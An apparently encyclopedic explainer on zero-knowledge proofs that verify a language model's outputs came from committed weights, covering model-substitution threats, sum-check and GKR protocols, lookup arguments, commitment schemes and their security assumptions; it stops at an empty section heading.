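# Zero-knowledge proofs of small language models, and what they show about claims made for a model

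## What is being checked, and what a zk-SNARK is

Many companies sell access to a language model without releasing its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The customer sends text to the company's servers, asks for a model by name, and gets text back. Often the company has published the named model's scores on standard tests. A zk-SNARK is a short cryptographic proof that the company could use to show that an answer came from a fixed set of weights, without revealing the weights. Since 2024, researchers have produced such proofs for a growing number of language models, many of them very small.

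### The buyer's problem

The customer takes two separate claims on trust: that the named model produced this answer, and that the model has the properties the company says it has, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). A company could serve the model it named but invent the score, or it could measure the score carefully and then answer customers with a cheaper model.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe two threats, a false score and a swapped model, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their example of a false score is a research paper that reports a high benchmark result for a model whose weights are private, so outsiders can't rerun the test. They consider a swapped model more dangerous and compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In their example, a vendor fine-tunes a model for safety and low bias, which lowers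 its performance somewhat, then reports the safety results but serves the version without the fine-tuning. The swap takes little effort, since the host only has to point the same web address at a different model.

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one advertised, usually a cheaper one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the forms it can take. A provider under heavy load may route requests to a smaller model or store the weights at lower precision. It may also skip layers, drop the earlier part of a long conversation, reduce hidden reasoning, or return a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Each of these saves money, and when substitution is rare, the visible text does not reveal any of them. A smaller model answers most easy questions well, and the advertised model may word its answers differently from one run to the next, so a single reply is weak evidence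 of which model produced it.

Parties other than the company that built the model can also tamper with what a customer receives. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) considers a routing service that sits between customer and developer and substitutes a model to cut costs, and an attacker who alters the text on its way to the customer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user who rents a cloud server to run a model and has no reason to trust the server's owner. Outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers later get, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes.

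Publishing the weights would settle part of this, because anyone with enough hardware could then rerun the benchmark, but a host could still swap models. Most providers that compete on quality will not publish their weights anyway, because, as Qu, Sun and colleagues explain in *zkGPT*, the weights are trade secrets.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers. If the text has s tokens and each list has d numbers, the result is a table with s rows and d columns. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass this table through a stack of layers (or blocks) that have the same form but different weights. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and d = 768.

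Each layer has two main steps. First, attention lets each token's row take in information from the rows of earlier tokens, in proportions that the layer computes from the rows. Then a small neural network transforms each row separately. Most of the arithmetic in both steps is multiplying the table by large matrices of weights. Between these multiplications, the layer performs operations such as exponentials, divisions and square roots, which are a small part of the ordinary computation but are hard to handle in a proof. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.

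A forward pass is one run through all the layers. For GPT-2, it involves more than 100 million multiplications, according to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026). The provider's software then picks the next token, either by taking the one with the highest score or by drawing at random in a way that favours high scores. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again. A 200-token answer therefore takes about 200 forward passes, and a proof of one pass accounts for only one token.

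Providers often quantise their models, storing the weights as low-precision numbers. Strong quantisation can cut a weight from 16 bits to 4, so the model needs about a quarter of the memory. It also answers faster, because the hardware has to read every weight in use from memory for each new token. Qu and colleagues use a scheme in which an integer q stands for the real number x = S(q − z), where S is a scale and z an offset. With S = 0.01 and z = 0, a weight of 0.2371 becomes the integer 24, which stands for 0.24. These rounding errors slightly change the model's output, so a customer who paid for the original has some reason to complain.

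Most proof systems need quantisation for a different reason. They work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers below a large prime with arithmetic that wraps around, and cannot directly handle the floating-point numbers that graphics processors use. The usual solution is to prove an integer version of the model. Song objects that the provider's servers do not run this version. On long texts, or where two tokens have nearly equal scores, the two versions can give different answers, and an honest provider then has no valid proof for the answer it gave.

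### The statement and its proof

A proof involves a prover, here the model provider, and a verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator. Qu and colleagues imagine a regulator that queries a service anonymously, demands proofs for the answers it received, and penalises a provider that cannot supply them. The prover sets out to convince the verifier of the following statement:

> I know weights W that match commitment C, and f(W, x) = y.

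Here f is the model's architecture, meaning the sequence of operations without the weights, x is the input and y is the output. In the basic case, f, C, x and y are public and W is secret. Wang's system can also keep the input private, in which case an auditor sees only a commitment to it, and Song's aims to conceal most details of the architecture.

The secret values that the prover uses to make the proof are the witness. They include the weights and also every intermediate result of the forward pass, which can take up far more space than the weights do. (South and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the record of input, output and weight hash that goes into the proof.)

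A commitment is a short string that the provider computes from the weights and publishes once. The simplest kind is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a fixed-length string so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. Wang uses the root of a Merkle tree, a hash of hashes that makes it possible to check one layer's weights without going through the rest. A commitment should prevent the provider from later presenting other weights as the committed ones, and it should reveal nothing useful about the weights. Without C, the statement would be nearly worthless, because a provider that had used a cheaper model could still truthfully claim to know some weights that give the output y.

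The words "I know" also matter, because a proof that suitable weights merely exist would establish almost nothing. A commitment is much shorter than the weights, so vast numbers of different weight settings share the same commitment, and almost certainly one of them would produce any given output. In practice, though, nobody can find a second setting that matches. The proof therefore has to show that the prover holds the weights, which is why the full name, zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, ends with "of knowledge".

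Any such system has to meet three basic requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement can convince the verifier. Soundness means that a verifier will accept a false statement only with negligible probability. Wang's version of it considers every efficient adversary that outputs a proof π* and an answer y* different from the true f(W, x), and requires that

Pr[the verifier accepts (π*, x, y*, C)] ≤ negl(λ).

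The number λ is the security parameter, typically 128, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. For a model of 32 layers at λ = 128, Wang bounds the chance of a successful forgery at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The guarantee holds only against "efficient" provers, meaning those with limited computing power, and only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Specialists therefore speak of an argument rather than a proof.

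Zero knowledge, the remaining requirement, means that the verifier learns nothing about the witness beyond what the public values already imply. Cryptographers define this precisely with a simulator, an algorithm that does not have the weights but still produces transcripts that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. If such an algorithm exists, a real proof cannot leak the weights. The model's answers still reveal information about it, however, and a competitor can train an imitation on enough of them. The proofs of South and colleagues also disclose the general architecture, such as whether the model is a transformer. None of this hides the customer's prompt from the provider, which has to read the prompt to answer it.

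"Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check. The zkGPT proof for GPT-2 is 101 kilobytes, while the model's weights would fill about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), and the prover does almost all of the computation.

A non-interactive proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time. Many protocols start out interactive, with the verifier sending random questions, and the Fiat–Shamir method then replaces those questions with the output of a hash function. Some earlier proof systems for language models do not allow this step. Qu and colleagues point out that these systems need a live exchange of gigabytes between prover and verifier. That would be a poor fit for a published score that thousands of people may want to check.

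Some zk-SNARKs also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers and must then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. The system of South and colleagues takes its parameters from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them discarded their share. Wang's system needs no trusted setup, but its security depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve.

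The statement covers one output. To cover a benchmark score, the provider proves it for every test question with the same C. The verifier then compares the outputs with the correct answers and computes the score, or the provider proves the score with a further proof. South and colleagues call this bundle a verifiable evaluation attestation. A customer who later receives an answer with a proof against the same C knows that it came from the weights that earned the score. A proof for the answer alone would not show how well the model performs.

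This statement is about what the provider knows, so it doesn't fully answer the customer's original question. It leaves open which machine wrote the text on the customer's screen. South and colleagues note that if the provider makes the proof afterwards, it shows that the provider has a model with the right hash that can produce y from x, but not that this model served y at the time. Song considers the difference harmless for a provider that must prove its answers, because redoing the computation takes at least as much work as running the right model originally.

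### What counts as small

South and colleagues wrote in 2024 that faster systems had made proofs possible for small language models, "prompting questions of verifiable evaluation of models". They used "small" loosely. The largest language model they tested had 250,000 parameters (individual weights), and they described the two systems they cited as handling models of similar size. But one of those systems, zkLLM, handles models with up to 13 billion parameters, according to Xia and colleagues.

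| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| nanoGPT, in the version used for proofs | 250,000 |
| GPT-2 small | about 124 million |
| Gemma 3, in the size proved | 270 million |
| Largest model proved with zkLLM | 13 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which 16.15 billion per token |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion, of which about 42 billion per token |

The open-source code nanoGPT is used to train models in the style of GPT-2. The version used in proofs is a toy model with four layers, which *Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes as the standard workload for comparing proof systems. Its answers have no commercial value, whereas Gemma 3 270M is a current product that Google offers for fine-tuning on narrow tasks. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, 170 million of its parameters are in the table that turns tokens into numbers and 100 million are in the transformer blocks. GPT-2 small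 has about 85 million in its blocks, so the two models' blocks are closer in size than their total parameter counts suggest.

The models in the last two rows of the table are closer in size to what people use in 2026, though developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish their sizes. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Researchers have recently extended proofs to models of this size. Anthropic and academic collaborators built a system called FlashProve and tested it on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick made from a 4-bit release of the weights. The exact parameter counts come from *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system.

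Everything down to the 13-billion row is small by the standards of current products. For proof systems, a more practical cutoff is roughly a billion parameters. Researchers have proved nanoGPT on a laptop and GPT-2 and Gemma 3 270M on ordinary CPU servers, whereas zkLLM's 13-billion-parameter proof ran on a data-centre graphics processor. The parameter count is only a rough guide to how much computation a proof takes, which depends more directly on how many operations the model performs. South and colleagues found that an image decoder with about a million parameters needed 2 million constraints (the equations that the witness has to satisfy), while nanoGPT, with a quarter as many parameters, needed 9.4 million.

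## How the computation of a language model becomes a proof

To prove a forward pass, the provider must restate it as equations in a finite field. Additions and multiplications carry over directly, but rounding, division, square roots and exponentials don't, and they account for much of the computation a proof requires. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) and *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues) handle multiplications in the same way but differ in how they handle the other operations, so they are the main examples here.

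### Keeping the numbers small

Multiplying two quantised numbers, each of the form x = S(q − z), also multiplies their scales. With S = 0.01 and z = 0, as before, 0.24 and 0.50 become 24 and 50. Their product is 1,200, and this integer has a scale of 0.0001. To get back to a scale of 0.01, the prover divides by 100 and obtains 12, which stands for 0.12. This step is rescaling. In general the prover computes

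q₃ = round((C₁/C₂) · q₁ · q₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are integers whose ratio is close to S₁S₂/S₃. Using a ratio of integers keeps real numbers out of the equations.

Without rescaling, the integers would soon outgrow the field. Qu and colleagues use 16-bit integers in a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so a product of sixteen such integers can exceed the largest field element and wrap around. GPT-2 performs several matrix multiplications in each of its 12 layers, one after another. After a wraparound, the equations would still hold, but the numbers in them would no longer correspond to anything in the model. But rescaling requires a rounding step after nearly every multiplication, and rounding is one of the operations that a field doesn't have.

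### Checking a matrix product at one random point

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the model's computation, but it is the easiest part to verify. Thaler introduced a protocol for verifying it in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) and explains the protocol in his textbook, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023). Both zkLLM and zkGPT use this protocol, which combines multilinear extensions with the sum-check protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992.

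Take two small matrices and their product:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the field has 101 elements. If the rows and columns have the numbers 0 and 1, each matrix is a function of two bits, M(row, column). The multilinear extension of M is the only polynomial that agrees with the matrix at those four positions and has degree at most one in each variable:

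M̃(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)·M(0,0) + (1−x)y·M(0,1) + x(1−y)·M(1,0) + xy·M(1,1).

Here x and y may be any field elements, so the polynomial has values at 10,201 points instead of four. For the three matrices it works out to

Ã(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
B̃(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
C̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

The ordinary rule for multiplying matrices also holds for the extensions, at every point:

C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0)·B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1)·B̃(1, y).

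The verifier can therefore check the equation at one random point instead of checking each entry of C. If the point is x = 10 and y = 4, for example, it computes C̃(10, 4) = 431, which is 27 modulo 101. It then has to determine whether the right-hand side is also 27 at this point.

Sum-check settles that question. The prover replaces the bit in the sum by a variable z and sends the polynomial

g(z) = Ã(10, z)·B̃(z, 4) = 88 + 51z + 2z².

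The verifier first checks that g(0) + g(1) equals 27. The two values are 88 and 40, and their sum, 128, is 27 modulo 101. But the prover might have made up a polynomial with the right sum, so the verifier picks another random number, say z = 7, and computes g(7) = 38. It also computes Ã(10, 7) = 28 and B̃(7, 4) = 23 from the original matrices. Their product, 644, is 38 modulo 101, which matches g(7), so the verifier accepts.

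Now suppose that the prover changes the last entry of C from 50 to 51. The false matrix differs from the true one in one entry out of four, but its extension differs from C̃ by xy, which is nonzero at 10,000 of the 10,201 points. At (10, 4) the false extension has the value 67. The honest polynomial g has the sum 27, so sending it would give the prover away. The prover needs some other polynomial h with h(0) + h(1) = 67, for example

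h(z) = 17 + 26z + 7z².

This passes the first check. But at z = 7, h equals 37, while the verifier calculates 38 from A and B, so it rejects.

The prover had built h to agree with g at z = 2 and z = 3, so the verifier would have accepted the false matrix if it had randomly chosen either number. No other h could do better, because two different quadratic polynomials agree at most at two points. A cheating prover can therefore succeed in two ways. The first random point may be one of the 201 where the false matrix and the true one have the same value, which has a probability of about 2 per cent. If it isn't, the second random number must be one of the two, out of 101, where h and g agree, which also has a probability of about 2 per cent. The best possible cheat therefore succeeds about 3.9 per cent of the time. In a field with 2²⁵⁴ elements, the same calculation gives roughly one chance in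 2²⁵².

Larger matrices need more rounds. When GPT-2 small multiplies its table of numbers by a weight matrix, each entry of the result is typically a sum of 768 products. The prover pads this sum with zeros to 1,024 terms, so that each term can be labeled with ten bits, and sum-check takes one round per bit. In every round the prover sends a quadratic polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the number left over from the previous round, then fixes the variable at a random value. Ten rounds reduce the claim about the whole sum to a claim about a single product, Ã at one random point times B̃ at another. Thaler shows that for v variables of degree at most d in a field F, a false claim gets through the rounds undetected with probability at most vd/|F|. Here v is 10 and d is 2, so the bound is 20/|F|.

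Freivalds' check is older and simpler. The verifier picks a random vector x and tests whether A(Bx) = Cx. This is also fast, but the verifier must have all of C. With sum-check, the prover can show that it computed an intermediate matrix correctly without sending it, which is essential for a model with dozens of such matrices between input and output.

The prover does little extra work because the protocol doesn't go through the multiplication step by step. The prover computes C by the fastest method available, then does extra work proportional to the number of entries in A and B. In measurements from Georgetown University's *Lecture 5*, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in the straightforward way took 2.17 seconds, and proving the result took another 0.03 seconds. The verifier needed 0.09 seconds, and the two parties exchanged 264 bytes. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, multiplication took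 18.23 seconds and the proof added 0.13 seconds.

Qu and colleagues reduce this work further. Most of it consists of combining the entries of each matrix column with random coefficients. They skip the padding zeros and compute the multiples of each coefficient in advance by repeated addition, which is practical because a 16-bit entry has only 65,536 possible values. For a 3,072 × 768 matrix from GPT-2, this replaces 8.4 million field multiplications and 4.2 million additions with about 4.5 million additions. They estimated a tenfold reduction and measured a 6.8-fold reduction in a test on a matrix multiplication of this size.

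### Chaining the layers

In the small example, the verifier had A and B and could do the last calculation alone. With a language model, it has neither, because B is a secret weight matrix and A is the output of the preceding layer, which the prover does not send. Instead, the prover states the values of Ã and B̃ at their random points and then has to prove that each is correct.

The verifier checks the value of B̃ using the commitment to the weights. The value of Ã is a claim about the output of the previous layer, so the prover and verifier can treat it as they treated the claim about C. They work backwards from the last layer to the first, reducing each layer's claim to one about the layer before. The verifier has the model's input, so it can check the final value itself.

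Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum developed this approach for any layered circuit of additions and multiplications, in a protocol called GKR after their initials. *GKR Protocol*, lecture notes from MIT, calls such proofs doubly efficient, meaning that the honest prover's work is at most polynomial in the length of the original computation, and ideally proportional to it, while the verifier does far less.

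In classical GKR, each gate can take inputs only from the layer directly below it. This is awkward for neural networks, because the weights of layer 12 would have to pass through all the earlier layers, which don't use them. Two 2021 papers, one by Zhang and colleagues and one introducing zkCNN, a system for image models, changed the protocol so that gates can also read directly from the input layer, where the weights are. zkGPT uses this version.

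The input is the table of numbers that the model makes from the text. Qu and colleagues treat that table as public, and the output they prove is also a table of numbers. The proof does not cover turning words into the input table or choosing a word from the output table, so a customer who wants a proof about text would need those steps checked too.

### Rounding, division and square roots

A division can be built out of additions and multiplications, for instance by splitting numbers into bits, but this is very inefficient. According to Qu and colleagues, one earlier system needed thousands of relations to prove a division or an exponential. The prover can instead do the division outside the proof, add the result to the witness, and prove only that the result is correct. Cryptographers call a value supplied this way "advice".

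Suppose that the prover says round(37/8) = 5. For a quotient a/b, a rounded value q is correct when

q − ½ ≤ a/b < q + ½.

Multiplying everything by 2b removes the fractions:

b(2q − 1) ≤ 2a < b(2q + 1).

With a = 37, b = 8 and q = 5, the lower bound is 8 × 9 = 72, the middle value is 74 and the upper bound is 8 × 11 = 88. Since 74 is at least 72 and below 88, q = 5 is correct. No other integer passes the check. For q = 4 the upper bound is 72, so 74 is too large, and for q = 6 the lower bound is 88, so 74 is too small.

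A finite field has no natural order, so "less than" needs a definition. The prover uses a range check, which shows that the distances from 74 to the two ends of the range, 74 − 72 = 2 and 87 − 74 = 13, are both in a public table of the integers from 0 to 15, the width of the range. With the false answer q = 4, the range runs from 56 to 71, and the distance to the upper end is 71 − 74 = −3. In the field of 101 elements, −3 equals 98, which isn't in the table.

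Square roots work in the same way. An integer q is the rounded square root of n if

(2q − 1)² ≤ 4n ≤ (2q + 1)² − 1.

For n = 40 and q = 6, the inequality is 121 ≤ 160 ≤ 168. Rescaling after a multiplication is also a division, by a known constant, so a model with millions of multiplications requires a great many range checks.

Qu and colleagues merge neighbouring roundings so that fewer checks are needed. Each layer of GPT-2 contains normalisation steps, which subtract the mean of a row of numbers from each number and divide by the row's standard deviation. Earlier systems rounded the mean, then the variance, then the square root, with a range check for each. zkGPT writes all three calculations as one formula and rounds once. For an input of 32 tokens, merging reduces the rounding checks for one normalisation, one attention step and one activation step from about 289,000 to about 154,000.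 Merging never makes the result less accurate, because a single rounding always gives the integer closest to the exact value of the formula.

Some functions are too difficult to handle even with this method, so the designers replace them. GPT-2's small networks use an activation function called GELU, a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. zkGPT uses a straight-line version of this curve and corrects it near zero with a cubic polynomial. Between −4 and 4, the substitute differs from GELU by at most 0.012. The proof is then about a model that uses the substitute, which is another small departure from the model the company trained.

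### Exponentials and lookup arguments

Exponentials occur in the softmax function, which attention uses to turn a row of scores z₁, …, zₙ into proportions that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The parties can check exponentials against a public table of inputs and rounded outputs, since no short polynomial inequality can confirm an exponential as one can a square root. They can write out this table because quantised inputs have only finitely many values. The prover then shows that each of its secret input-output pairs is a row of the table, without revealing which one. This kind of protocol is called a lookup argument, and the range checks above need one too.

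A softmax depends on a whole row of scores, so a single lookup table for it would be too large. Qu and colleagues calculate that a table for rows of 32 numbers with 16 bits each would need 2⁵¹² entries. They instead subtract the largest score in the row, look up one exponential at a time in a fairly small table, and handle the division with a range check.

zkGPT's range checks need much larger tables, sometimes with more than 2³² entries. For these it uses Lasso, a lookup argument by Setty, Thaler and Wahby that avoids writing out the full table if the table has enough structure. A 32-bit number is in range when its two 16-bit halves are, so two small tables can replace one large one. For m lookups in a table of n entries split into c parts, the prover's main work is committing to about 3cm + c·n^(1/c) field elements. With n = 2³² and c = 2, the second term is about 131,000, compared with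 more than four billion entries in the full table. Even so, lookups took more than half of the proving time in zkGPT's final version.

Sun and colleagues designed their own lookup argument, tlookup, to suit graphics processors. It uses an identity between sums of fractions. Let the secret values be 3, 1, 3, 2 and the public table 0, 1, 2, 3. The prover counts how often each table entry occurs, which gives 0, 1, 1, 2, and then

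1/(X+3) + 1/(X+1) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+2) = 0/X + 1/(X+1) + 1/(X+2) + 2/(X+3).

If one of the secret values were 9, the left side would contain the term 1/(X+9), which no set of counts could produce on the right. The prover commits to its values and counts, and the verifier then chooses a random number β for X. They run sum-check to confirm that the sums agree and that the prover computed each fraction correctly. A graphics processor can compute all the fractions at once, whereas most earlier lookup arguments require going through the table in sequence.

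For a function such as the exponential, the prover has to show that an input and an output are in the same row of the table. After the prover commits to both, the verifier picks a random α. The parties then replace each pair (x, y) in both the secret data and the table with the single number x + αy, so one lookup can check both columns.

An honest prover can fail at tlookup if β happens to make one of the denominators zero. The field has about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so this is a purely theoretical concern, and Sun and colleagues never saw it happen.

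A second protocol, zkAttn, builds on tlookup to handle attention. It avoids the division in softmax by shifting the scores. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, and if that number is the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, the denominator becomes 1. The softmax is then just the exponential of each shifted score. Proving that the logarithm was computed correctly would be hard, so the prover supplies the shift without proving how it was computed, and the protocol checks that the resulting exponentials in each row add up to 1.

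The shifted scores still have far too many possible values for one table. zkAttn splits each score into digits and uses the rule that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. In decimal terms,

exp(−2.37) = exp(−2) × exp(−0.3) × exp(−0.07) = 0.135 × 0.741 × 0.932 ≈ 0.093,

so three tables of ten entries do the work of one table of a thousand. In their experiments Sun and colleagues used five digits, each with 65,536 possible values. A single table for all the combinations would have 2⁸⁰ entries. The three lowest digits barely affect the result, so the protocol only checks that they are in range and treats their exponentials as 1.

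These shortcuts introduce errors, so the row sums come out slightly above or below 1. The check has to accept a small range around the right value, which gives the prover some freedom in choosing the shift. A valid zkLLM proof therefore confirms the attention step only to within a tolerance, whereas zkGPT's range checks allow exactly one integer. Sun and colleagues put the total error at about 0.01, which they compare to the rounding error of commonly used 16-bit floating-point numbers. They also use zkAttn for activation functions, because their versions of these functions are built on the sigmoid, which is a softmax over two scores, one of which is zero.

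*Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a talk on proofs for AI models, describes more recent work on the same bottleneck. This work includes lookups for exponentials whose proving time grows more slowly than the size of the table, and a compiler that expresses matrix multiplication, attention and other linear steps as a single type of constraint.

### Committing to the weights

Nothing described so far hides the weights or ties them to a published model. ZKProof (2020), a standards initiative for this kind of cryptography, explains that sum-check alone isn't zero-knowledge, and that its proofs of statements about a secret witness aren't shorter than the witness. This is because the last step requires evaluating the extension of the secret weights at a random point, and without further cryptography, the prover would have to send the weights.

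A polynomial commitment solves this problem. The prover publishes a commitment to the table of weights and can later state the value of the table's multilinear extension at any point, with a short proof that the value fits the commitment. Both zkLLM and zkGPT use the Hyrax scheme, which works in a group of points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a known point by a secret number is easy there, but recovering the number from the result (the discrete logarithm problem) is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for ordinary computers. To commit to a row of weights, the prover multiplies each weight by its own fixed point on the curve, adds up the results, and adds a random multiple of one more point to hide the weights.

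Hyrax arranges the weights in a square and commits to each row, so the size of the commitment grows with the square root of the number of weights. Sun and colleagues report an 11-megabyte commitment for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. That is much larger than a hash but far smaller than the weights themselves, which take up roughly 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

The prover uses one commitment to the weights for all customers, but the advice and the values for the lookups depend on the input, so it makes new commitments to them for every proof. It must do this before it learns the verifier's random numbers, because otherwise it could choose its advice to fit those numbers.

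Commitments hide the weights, but the sum-check messages can still leak information. In the small example, the coefficients 88, 51 and 2 depend on the entries of B, and a verifier who collected enough such polynomials could solve for B. The usual remedy is to mask each message by adding a random polynomial in a way that still lets the verifier carry out its checks. Sun and colleagues state a zero-knowledge theorem that assumes the prover uses a masked version of sum-check. Qu and colleagues mention that masking can be added to zkGPT, but they formally analyze only completeness and soundness.

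### Removing the verifier's questions

So far the verifier has supplied random numbers during the protocol. Fiat–Shamir replaces them with hashes, and what goes into each hash matters. In the earlier example, the cheating prover could have sent h and passed if it had known beforehand that the verifier would pick z = 2. With Fiat–Shamir, z is the hash of everything up to that point, including the polynomial. Changing the polynomial changes z, so the prover can't design the polynomial to match z.

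The prover can keep trying, however, because many polynomials have the required sum of 67 and each hashes to a different z. In the field of 101 elements, about 50 attempts would be enough to find one that works. A live verifier would notice 49 failures, but nobody sees the attempts a prover makes on its own computer. For this reason, Thaler distinguishes live protocols, some of which can tolerate a modest chance of error, from non-interactive proofs, for which the usual recommendation is a security level of at least 100 or 128 bits. This means that forging a proof should take about 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps.

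The hash must also include the statement the prover wants to prove, such as the model's input. Leaving the statement out has caused serious vulnerabilities in deployed software.

The security argument for Fiat–Shamir replaces the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary function whose answers are completely random. Older analyses in this setting gave useful results only for protocols with a small, fixed number of rounds, and a proof for a language model needs thousands. In 2019 Canetti and colleagues proved that in protocols based on sum-check, including GKR, each round gives a prover that has made a false claim only a negligible chance of escaping detection, so retrying a round gains it very little. This makes the non-interactive version secure with a random oracle. Real hash functions are fixed programs, however, and cryptographers have constructed artificial protocols that are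 secure with a random oracle but insecure with every actual hash function. Thaler wrote in 2023 that no deployed protocol had been broken in this way, but security with a real hash function remains a well-supported assumption rather than a theorem.

### Plonk and GKR

Several systems in this field, including the one South and colleagues used, belong to a different family descended from Plonk, which Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru introduced in 2019. A Plonk-style prover writes the computation into a large table. Each cell holds an input, a weight or an intermediate value, and each row must satisfy an equation. Additional constraints require cells to be equal where the same value appears more than once. The prover can handle any program that fits in the table, whatever its structure, and can use lookups for operations that are poorly suited to equations.

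*ZKML Notes*, a collection of reading and lecture notes, summarises how Kang and colleagues applied this approach to image models in 2022. They designed row equations, called custom gates, that cover a sum of several products or a division in one row, and they used lookups for non-linear functions. According to the notes, a circuit that spells out every operation of VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters, needs about 2³² gates for one prediction, while two general-purpose provers of the time could handle about 2²⁵ and 2²⁶.

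Transformers fit this design badly because they use each weight many times. When GPT-2 processes 32 tokens, multiplying by one 768 × 3,072 weight matrix involves about 75 million products. In a straightforward Plonk-style layout, all of them need room in the table, and each weight appears 32 times, once for every token. Custom gates pack several products into a row, but their inputs still occupy cells.

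The prover then treats each column of n cells in this table as the values of one polynomial and uses fast Fourier transforms to switch between the polynomial's values and its coefficients. A transform takes on the order of n log n steps and needs the whole column in memory. The prover also commits to the columns using elliptic-curve operations, which take far more computation than field multiplications.

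A sum-check prover handles the same multiplication by reading through the two input matrices, which have about 2.4 million entries in total. For this step, it commits to the 98,304 numbers of the rounded output and the values for their range checks, but not to the individual products. The difference grows with the length of the text. Going from 32 to 64 tokens doubles the number of products to about 151 million, while the input matrices grow by only about 1 per cent because the weights stay the same. Attention is less favourable for both families, because the number of scores rises with the square of the number of tokens and every score needs an exponential.

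*Understanding GKR*, an explainer from the blockchain software company ChainSafe, reports that the work of modern GKR provers grows in proportion to the size of the computation, with no logarithmic factor. For matrix multiplication, the prover can be less than ten times slower than a program that only evaluates the circuit. Qu and colleagues compared zkGPT with ZKML, a Plonk-style system that had produced a proof for GPT-2. Even on a single processor thread and without its main optimisations, zkGPT was about 13 times faster, which they attribute mainly to its not using Fourier transforms. The two programs differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the transforms.

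Plonk-style systems have the advantage that their proofs can be very short. ZKML's proof for GPT-2, for example, is less than a tenth of the size of zkGPT's. They can also check all rows independently, whereas a GKR prover has to finish one layer before it gets the random numbers for the next, which leaves many processor cores idle. zkGPT borrows the idea of independent checks from Plonk. Its prover has already committed to the rounded result of every step, so each step can be checked separately against its committed inputs and outputs. The prover can then place the checks for different layers side by side and work on them in parallel, a technique called circuit squeeze.

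### What the theory guarantees

If the model's output is false, at least one of the equations behind it is false too. Qu and colleagues prove soundness by considering two cases. If the advice is correct, the prover must have lied about an addition or multiplication, which GKR detects. If some of the advice is wrong, a range check, a table lookup or an arithmetic relation must fail. The prover can avoid detection only if a random number happens to be one of a few bad values. Even over ten thousand rounds, in a field of 2²⁵⁴ elements, the chance of this is below 2⁻²³⁰.

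That part of the argument needs no unproven assumptions, but it covers only a live protocol in which the prover can't alter its committed values. The commitment and the hash function bring in assumptions about what is hard to compute, and these determine how secure the whole system is. There are several kinds of commitment to choose from:

| Commitment scheme | Security depends on | Trusted setup | Against a large quantum computer |
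|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | Problems on elliptic curves with pairings | Yes | Broken |
| Hyrax | Discrete logarithms | No | Broken |
| FRI, Ligero, Brakedown | Hash functions | No | No known break |

KZG keeps its proofs extremely short by using pairings, an operation on certain elliptic curves, but it needs a trusted setup. zkLLM and zkGPT avoid this setup by using Hyrax.

The level of security depends on the curve. zkGPT uses BN254, which provides about 100 bits of security, according to Qu and colleagues. This just meets the lower of the two recommended levels. It is by far the weakest part of the system's security, since the chance that a lucky random number lets a false proof pass is far smaller. Sun and colleagues use BLS12-381, which cryptographers generally rate at somewhat under 128 bits. Nobody could carry out 2¹⁰⁰ operations with present computers, so the difference between the curves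 matters mainly for proofs that have to remain convincing for decades.

A large quantum computer would make it possible to forge proofs in zkLLM, zkGPT, Wang's NanoZK and the system of South and colleagues, because they rely on the discrete logarithm problem being hard and Shor's algorithm solves it efficiently. A provider with such a machine could open its old commitment to any weights it liked, and so produce a valid proof that its model gave an answer it never gave. The commitment would still hide the weights, at least in Hyrax. The random multiple that the prover adds to each row makes every possible row of weights equally consistent with the commitment, so no amount of computing power can extract the weights from it. Schemes based on hash functions avoid this risk of forgery but usually have larger proofs.

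All these guarantees apply only to the equations that the designers wrote down. If a programmer forgets one of the range checks, the theorem still holds for the remaining equations, but a provider can produce a valid proof for a false output without breaking any cryptography.

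## Measured proofs of a single forward pass

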